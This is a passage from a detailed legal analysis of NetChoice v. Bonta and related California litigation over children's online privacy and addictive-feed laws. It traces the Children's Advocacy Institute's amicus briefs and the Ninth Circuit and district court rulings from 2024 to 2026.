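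This evidence is good, but much of it concerns harm that Freeman had already accepted. Freeman objected that the rule would also stop useful recommendations and that "best interests" had no objective meaning. The coalition answered that the Act allows profiling in a child's best interests, which repeats the exception without clarifying it. The labels for gambling and alcohol could even support a narrower law that banned targeted advertising but allowed other recommendations.

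CCIA concentrated on those other recommendations. It asked whether a streaming service could still suggest *Blue Planet* to a child who had watched *Planet Earth*, or whether a search for nearby hospitals could still use the searcher's location. The hospital example is weak, because the Act allows profiling needed to provide a requested feature. The *Blue Planet* example is harder to answer, and the coalition did not address such suggestions.

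Some of the coalition's other evidence had little to do with the profiling rule. The coalition cited a study in which young people received more than 237 phone notifications on a typical day, but a company can send notifications without profiling anyone. It also cited an algorithm that predicts how students will do at school. The article behind that example was about the state of Wisconsin, which a California law on private businesses would not apply to.

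The coalition's figures for advertising also conflict. It put digital advertising to children at $2.9 billion worldwide in 2021. On the next page it predicted, citing the demographer Mark McCrindle, that more than $5.39 trillion would be spent on child-targeted advertising worldwide by the end of 2024. The second figure is about 1,860 times the first. The first covers only digital advertising, but that cannot explain the gap. The coalition reported that American advertising around children's content had grown by almost 50 per cent in 2022. If worldwide digital spending had grown that fast for three years in a row, it would have reached about $10 billion, and the predicted figure is still about 550 times that.

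The larger number is several times what advertisers worldwide spend in a year to reach people of all ages. The lawyers took it from a publication called *The Business Case for Understanding Generation Alpha*, and it may be an estimate of that generation's total spending or economic weight. No legal argument depended on the number, but the error was careless, especially in a brief where the lawyers accused the trial judge of speculating.

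### CAI's part in the other rounds

CAI probably also signed Fairplay's trial-court brief in 2023. In the published decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California names Laura Garrett, a lawyer at the Social Media Victims Law Center, as counsel for CAI and fifteen others. Seven of these sixteen, including CAI, also signed the December brief. MediaPost's report from the time, *Watchdogs Urge Judge To Uphold California Kids' Online Safety Law*, also refers to several groups alongside Fairplay. The groups argued that platforms' designs and recommendation systems harm children, partly by keeping them online for longer, and that an injunction would leave children without protection.

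There is no sign that CAI took part in the second round, after the case returned to Freeman. EPIC lists three briefs for California in December 2024, from itself, Common Sense Media and a group of design researchers, though CAI could have joined one of them without being named in the list. The same three camps filed again on appeal in June 2025. The design brief came from the Tech Justice Law Project, a Princeton University centre and eleven individuals, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, CITP, and 11 Design Scholars and Practitioners File Amicus Brief* (2025).

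### The brief that CAI wrote itself

CAI took a much larger part in the litigation over SB 976, a 2024 California law on addictive feeds. The law generally bars platforms from showing minors feeds personalised from their past viewing or other information about them, unless a parent consents. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025), from the California Attorney General's office, reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed most of the law to take effect in September 2025, while a trade association's challenge continued. TikTok, Meta and Google then filed their own suits seeking injunctions.

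The Children's Advocacy Institute (CAI) filed a brief supporting California on 26 February 2026, joined by Fairplay and the Organization for Social Media Safety. This time CAI's own lawyers, led by Ed Howard, represented the group, and no outsider wrote or paid for any of the brief. CAI said its research for AB 2408, the addiction bill that failed in 2022, had served as a foundation for SB 976.

Most of the brief is about harm to children, and the First Amendment section is only about two pages long. CAI first argued that no court has recognised a right to addict people to a product while communicating with them. It added that no court has given children an unlimited right to receive anything a stranger sends, and quoted *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989) on the state's interest in protecting minors. *Sable* is an awkward authority because the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent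 telephone messages in that case. CAI also argued that platforms have no right to their favourite way of delivering content when less harmful ones exist.

Its main argument was that an automated feed may express nobody's message. CAI quoted an internal Meta description of an algorithm that pursues engagement in a "maximally empirical, principle-less way". Software that promotes whatever keeps a teenager watching does so regardless of whether the company likes the video. CAI also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett had suggested that the use of AI might weaken the link between a platform's choices and human expression. CAI argued that the companies had not shown that people had enough control over the feeds.

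In 2023 the coalition argued from the companies' business model, in effect claiming that firms that make their money from data are not really speakers. CAI's 2026 argument is much narrower. CAI accepts that the videos in a feed are protected speech but questions whether ordering them automatically adds a message from the company. The answer depends on evidence about how a particular feed works. The argument would do little to defend the DPIA, which, unlike SB 976's feed rule, requires a company's staff to write a report of their own judgments.

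One weakness in the argument is that people at the company still choose the algorithm's goals and may set limits on it. In its own evidence, CAI mentioned Instagram's "Sensitive Content Controls", which are meant to restrict what teenagers' feeds recommend. CAI also devoted several pages to suicide videos, eating disorders and sex trafficking. These are serious dangers, but stressing them makes it easier for the companies to say that California is really regulating content.

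Judge Edward Davila denied all three companies' motions on 5 August 2026. He found they had not shown that their feeds "convey an expressive message or reflect human editorial judgment", according to MLex's *Meta, TikTok, Google denied injunction against Calif. social-media addiction law* (2026). He reasoned that the companies rely on predictions of what will keep each user engaged, and he compared the algorithms to a mirror, as Swift (2026) reported in *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law*.

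That is close to CAI's main argument, but it probably did not come from CAI. Davila had already made the same point about engagement algorithms in a 2024 decision, which CAI quoted to him.

Clay Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, called the ruling a blow to the platforms' First Amendment rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content they enjoy (*A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights, Users' Interests*, 2026). The companies appealed, and later in August Davila refused to block the feed rules during the appeal because he saw no irreparable harm in complying (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). The three companies have since challenged a newer California law on feeds and autoplay for under-16s, according to The Dispute Index (*Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay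 limits*, 2026).

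## What the courts decided from 2024 to 2026

Three Ninth Circuit judges, Milan Smith, Mark Bennett and Anthony Johnstone, heard California's appeal on 17 July 2024 and ruled on 16 August. They kept the injunction against the DPIA requirement and lifted it for almost everything else. Freeman blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, and a year later the same three judges lifted much of her second injunction. Smith wrote both opinions, and nobody dissented from either.

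### Moody and the full range of a law's applications

While the first appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on content moderation. The justices criticized the parties and lower courts for considering only a few prominent applications of the laws. Under *Moody*, a judge hearing a facial challenge must first work out which activities by which businesses the law regulates, then weigh its unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones.

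The Design Code's rule against using a child's data for a new purpose might stop a video app from using old search records to choose what a teenager sees next, which is arguably an editorial decision. It might also stop a ticket seller from passing a teenager's address to a marketing firm, which has much less to do with publishing. To win a facial challenge to the rule, NetChoice has to show that cases like the video app's substantially outweigh cases like the ticket seller's.

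### The DPIA as compelled opinion

The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) requirement did not survive these rulings because the judges found no valid applications to weigh against the invalid ones. In the Ninth Circuit's 2024 opinion, Judge Smith reasoned that the requirement raises the same First Amendment problem in every application, because every covered business has to ask whether children might come across harmful content, even if it concludes that they won't.

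The panel held that the requirement compels speech because it makes businesses give opinions on what could harm children. California had argued that the reports are confidential, but the Supreme Court held in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) that the First Amendment can apply to disclosures made only to the government.

The panel also accepted NetChoice's censorship argument. California said that the plan to reduce risks concerned only data practices, but the judges read the Act as defining those practices through the eight DPIA questions, several of which are about content. At the hearing, the state's lawyer suggested that a company could measure the risk without deciding what is harmful. The judges tested this on the state's own example, a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more material about them. The company can't tell whether that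 material is a risk until it decides which content about eating disorders is harmful.

Judge Freeman had assumed in 2023 that the lenient test for commercial speech applied, but the Ninth Circuit panel held that strict scrutiny did. The panel reasoned that a company has no clear economic reason to write a DPIA, and it agreed with CCIA that the report is neither commercial speech nor covered by *Zauderer*. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, pointed out that this assumes businesses can engage in non-commercial speech.

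The panel found the DPIA requirement likely to fail strict scrutiny because California had less restrictive options: encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters, teaching families to use them, and enforcing existing criminal law. These options address concerns about content better than concerns about design, since a filter would not stop an app from recommending young streamers to adults they don't know. The panel said California could have required companies to report on their data practices and product design without referring to content. It did not decide whether a DPIA limited to sensitive data and features that prolong use would be constitutional.

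The decision was a defeat for the Fairplay brief, which CAI signed. The opinion lists Fairplay's lawyers but does not discuss their brief. The judges instead answered a similar argument from the Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology, which had warned that Freeman's reasoning threatened other DPIA laws. They compared the Design Code with a California rule that makes very large data businesses report how many requests they receive to delete or correct personal information. That rule was easy to distinguish because counting requests takes no judgment, whereas Fairplay's better examples, such as the banks' living wills, do. The panel came closer to answering those examples when it said that a duty to report some kinds of risk "might not create a problem". It objected to making companies report the risk that children will see disfavoured speech.

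### What the judges sent back in 2024

Freeman had ruled against the other challenged provisions largely by considering social media companies and their moderation policies. The panel said this treated a facial challenge like an as-applied one. It was unclear, for example, whether a dark pattern is speech. The duty to write privacy notices in suitable language always compels speech, but much of that speech is probably factual, so *Zauderer* might protect the duty. The judges vacated the injunction against these provisions and told Freeman to reconsider them.

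They also disagreed with her about severability, the question of whether the rest of a law survives when part of it falls. California law sets three conditions:

- **Grammatical:** the remaining text must still make sense without the invalid part.
- **Functional:** the remaining rules must be able to operate without it.
- **Volitional:** the legislature would have passed the rest even if it had known that the invalid part would fail.

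Several provisions were blocked along with the DPIA requirement because they refer to it and could not be grammatically separated from it, including the one giving companies 90 days to cure violations. But the panel doubted that the rest of the Act depended on that opportunity to cure. The requirement to tell children when someone is tracking them, for example, can operate without a DPIA.

NetChoice's victory therefore left its members with less protection, because the state could now sue a company for breaking the surviving rules without first giving it time to fix the problem. NetChoice used this as one of its arguments for blocking the rest of the law.

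### Freeman blocks the whole Act again

NetChoice filed an amended complaint and a second motion for a preliminary injunction in the autumn of 2024. Freeman heard the motion on 23 January 2025, and California agreed not to enforce the provisions that were not blocked before 5 April. She granted the injunction on 13 March in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

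NetChoice made a new argument that the phrase "likely to be accessed by children" defines covered services by their content, so every duty in the Act applies because of content and faces strict scrutiny. This was also a clever response to *Moody* because every application of the Act involves the definition, so on NetChoice's view there would be no constitutional applications to weigh against the unconstitutional ones.

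Freeman agreed, relying on *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a town code that treated signs differently according to their message. Some of the Act's indicators, such as cartoons and celebrities who appeal to children, plainly involve content. California cited *City of Austin v. Reagan* (2022), where the Court held that a rule can be content-neutral even if an official has to read a sign to apply it. Freeman answered that officials in Austin read the signs only to decide whether they advertised something on the same premises.

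According to Freeman, California did not identify any application of the Act that did not involve speech, and it did not try to satisfy strict scrutiny. The state's expert, Jenny Radesky, linked life online to lost sleep, bullying and sexual exploitation. NetChoice's expert, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, denied that anyone had shown a causal effect on mental health. Because the experts disagreed, Freeman concluded that the state had not met its burden.

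Her reading of the definition is hard to apply to the indicators based on audience figures, which don't mention content. Iorio (2025), in *Judge in California Age-Appropriate Design Code Case Gets the First Amendment Wrong*, an analysis for EPIC, objected that the ruling called into question every law that specially protects children online, including COPPA. This seems right, since COPPA's test of whether a site is "directed to children" seems to depend on content at least as much as the California definition does.

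In case the appeal judges rejected her approach, Freeman also ruled on seven individual provisions. She rejected NetChoice's free-speech challenge to the data-use limits. The challenge covered only their effect on publishing "content", and she found that NetChoice had never made clear what that word included. The challenge to the dark patterns ban failed for a similar reason. She still blocked both provisions because their terms were too vague.

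Freeman ruled against the duty to enforce published policies on free-speech and vagueness grounds, so far as it applied to content rules. The New York Times, for example, asks commenters to use "respectful language", and she did not want the Attorney General deciding what that means. She found the age-estimation requirement clear enough, but ruled that it failed strict scrutiny. Evidence of a French prototype for privacy-preserving age checks, which Fairplay's coalition had also promoted, did not persuade her because nothing showed that the prototype was widely available to American businesses.

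NetChoice had added as-applied claims but gave them one sentence in its motion, and Freeman denied an injunction on those claims. She also found that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to succeed on its claims based on COPPA, Section 230 or the Commerce Clause.

On severability, the judge now accepted that the rest of the Act could function without the DPIA requirement. But she could not say "with confidence" that legislators would have passed the Act without giving businesses time to cure violations. The bill had no cure period in June 2022, a 45-day period on 11 August and a 90-day period on 22 August, and only the last version passed.

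### Coverage and age estimation in 2026

California appealed, and the Ninth Circuit panel ruled on 12 March 2026. In the panel's opinion, Smith wrote that any one of the six indicators is enough. A company can therefore learn from its user figures that the Act covers it, without examining anything it publishes. On appeal, California gave examples of the kind that Freeman had found missing, including Lyft, StubHub, Venmo and Peloton.

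The judges acknowledged that few children might use these services. The record did not show whether this was true, and NetChoice had the burden of proving it. The judges also acknowledged that surveying every app and service the Act might reach could be "daunting, if not impossible", but they still required it of anyone who brings a facial challenge.

One slightly perverse consequence is that the more kinds of business a law regulates, the harder it is to challenge as a whole. NetChoice can still bring an as-applied challenge for particular members, such as a publisher. But if it sues before the state enforces the law, NetChoice must show a genuine threat of enforcement, and a win would protect fewer companies.

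The panel was also sceptical that age estimation restricts what anyone can read. A company can avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the children's privacy protections, and it can still publish whatever it likes. Freeman had assumed that companies would have to collect new personal information, although California had evidence of methods that didn't require any. The judges added that adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification, quoting *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites.

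But the age-estimation provision could still be struck down. A company's age estimates must be as certain as the risks of its "data management practices" warrant, and the panel had interpreted that phrase in the DPIA rules to include exposure to harmful content. If the phrase means the same here, a company might again have to judge content before deciding how carefully to check ages. The panel left that question to Judge Freeman.

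Fairplay's coalition is not among the outside parties listed in the 2026 opinion. In 2023 it had argued that large platforms already hold enough data to estimate ages, and the panel made a similar point about methods that collect nothing new. But the judges relied more on NetChoice's inadequate record and on the alternative to age estimation that the coalition had left out. They did not decide whether age checks deter people from reading.

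### Why the data-use limits are too vague

The panel upheld the injunction against four data-use limits and the dark patterns ban solely on vagueness grounds. A law can be too vague because its meaning is unclear or because it invites arbitrary enforcement, and courts are stricter about both when speech is at stake.

California argued that "materially detrimental" has a plain meaning and gave examples, such as using a child's data to connect her with someone who wants to exploit her sexually. The judges thought these examples were too easy to help much, and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. If autoplay kept one teenager awake until two in the morning, the video app's lawyers could not tell from the Act whether that counted. Because the Act refers to "a child", harm to that one teenager might be enough for a violation.

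The state also pointed out that a company must know, or have reason to know, of the harm to be liable. A knowledge requirement often cures vagueness. For example, someone who sells a chemical with reason to believe that the buyer will make illegal drugs can tell what the law forbids, because it is clear what illegal drugs are. But a company may know exactly how much sleep its users lose and still not know whether the loss is a "material detriment".

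For "best interests", California relied on family law, where judges have used the phrase for decades. The panel answered that a family judge decides about one child on detailed evidence, while a company would have to decide in advance for every child who might use its service.

This part of the opinion is persuasive about the ban on harmful uses of data, which depends entirely on the vague words. It is less persuasive about the rules on profiling, unnecessary collection and new uses of old data, where "best interests" appears only in an exception. A company could avoid the vagueness by never relying on that exception. The profiling rule also has a separate exception for features that a child is knowingly using. The judges did not explain why an unclear exception makes the prohibition itself unclear, though a company that cannot tell how far an exception reaches may give up uses of data that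 the law allows.

The injunction also blocks the whole dark patterns provision, even though NetChoice had told Judge Freeman that it did not challenge the part that bans tricking children into handing over data or giving up privacy. The rule on default privacy settings has the same "best interests" exception, but it is no longer blocked because NetChoice did not challenge it separately in its second request for an injunction.

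The profiling limit failed for a reason that the brief CAI signed had not addressed. The panel did not rule on the coalition's claim that such limits regulate a data business rather than speech. California could try to fix the provision by defining its terms, but that would not have saved the DPIA requirement.

The judges again declined to decide severability and sent the question back to the district court. They thought Freeman had given too much weight to the bill's timetable, since the August amendments also changed the rules on age estimation and dark patterns and exempted broadband services. Nobody had shown that the bill passed because of the 90-day period.

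### What remains blocked

| Provision | August 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 | Status after the 2026 ruling | The brief CAI signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA, risk plan and 90-day cure period | Block kept: compelled speech | Still blocked | Not at issue | Blocked | Reasoning rejected |
| Age estimation | Block lifted | Blocked: free speech | Block lifted | Not blocked; back before Freeman | Some overlap, but the state won mainly on other grounds |
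| Profiling | Block lifted | Blocked: vague | Block kept: vague | Blocked | Decided on a ground it did not address |
| Harmful use, unnecessary collection or sharing, and new uses of data | Block lifted | Blocked: vague | Block kept: vague | Blocked | Not argued |
| Dark patterns | Block lifted | Blocked: vague | Block kept: vague | Blocked | Not argued |
| Enforcing published policies | Block lifted | Blocked for content rules: free speech and vague | Not at issue, but see below | Unclear | Not argued |
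| Default settings and clear notices | Block lifted | Blocked with the whole Act | Block lifted | Not blocked | Not argued |
| Precise location, tracking signals, reporting tools and limits on age data | Block lifted | Blocked with the whole Act | Block lifted | Not blocked | Not argued |

It is unclear whether the injunction still blocks the duty to enforce published policies. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that this duty was not part of the appeal, but at the end of the opinion it vacated "the remainder" of the injunction. Judge Freeman may have to decide which statement controls.

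Under the 2026 ruling, the video app could add live streaming without writing a DPIA, and the state could not enforce the profiling rule against the app's feed. The company would still have to estimate ages or protect everyone as if they were children, make teenagers' accounts private by default and limit its use of precise location. If it failed to meet any of these requirements, it would have no statutory right to 90 days to fix the mistake.

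Both sides claimed victory. Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) called the ruling "a huge win" and said that the court had upheld the Act's constitutionality. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) described it as the circuit's third rebuke of NetChoice's litigation tactics. NetChoice announced a "major victory". It counted six challenged provisions, with five still blocked and the sixth "hanging by a thread". That count leaves out the policy-enforcement duty, which would have been a seventh provision.

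Common Sense overstated the result, since the judges found only that NetChoice had not proved its case against parts of the Act. NetChoice also overstated it by saying the judges had found a majority of the law unconstitutional. Nine of the Act's eighteen numbered duties and prohibitions are blocked, eight are not and one is uncertain, and the rulings on the blocked ones are preliminary. Measured by the importance of the provisions, NetChoice did better than an even split suggests. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) noted that several of the most consequential provisions remained blocked. These include the main limits on what companies may do with children's data. EPIC has the better case on legal method, because the panel made it much harder to block a broad law all at once.

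In May, Johnson (2026) argued in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that legislators could learn from the rulings. Johnson had written Common Sense's brief in the case. Wicks's AB 2246 was before the Legislature that year.

Lawyers disagreed about the ruling's immediate effect. Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* told companies that many provisions were now enforceable. Holland & Knight (2026) cautioned that the Act might go unenforced for some time if California again agreed to a temporary stay, as it had when NetChoice renewed its challenge after the first appeal. NetChoice promised to make "a full showing" before Freeman, but in July its case page still listed the March ruling as the latest development.
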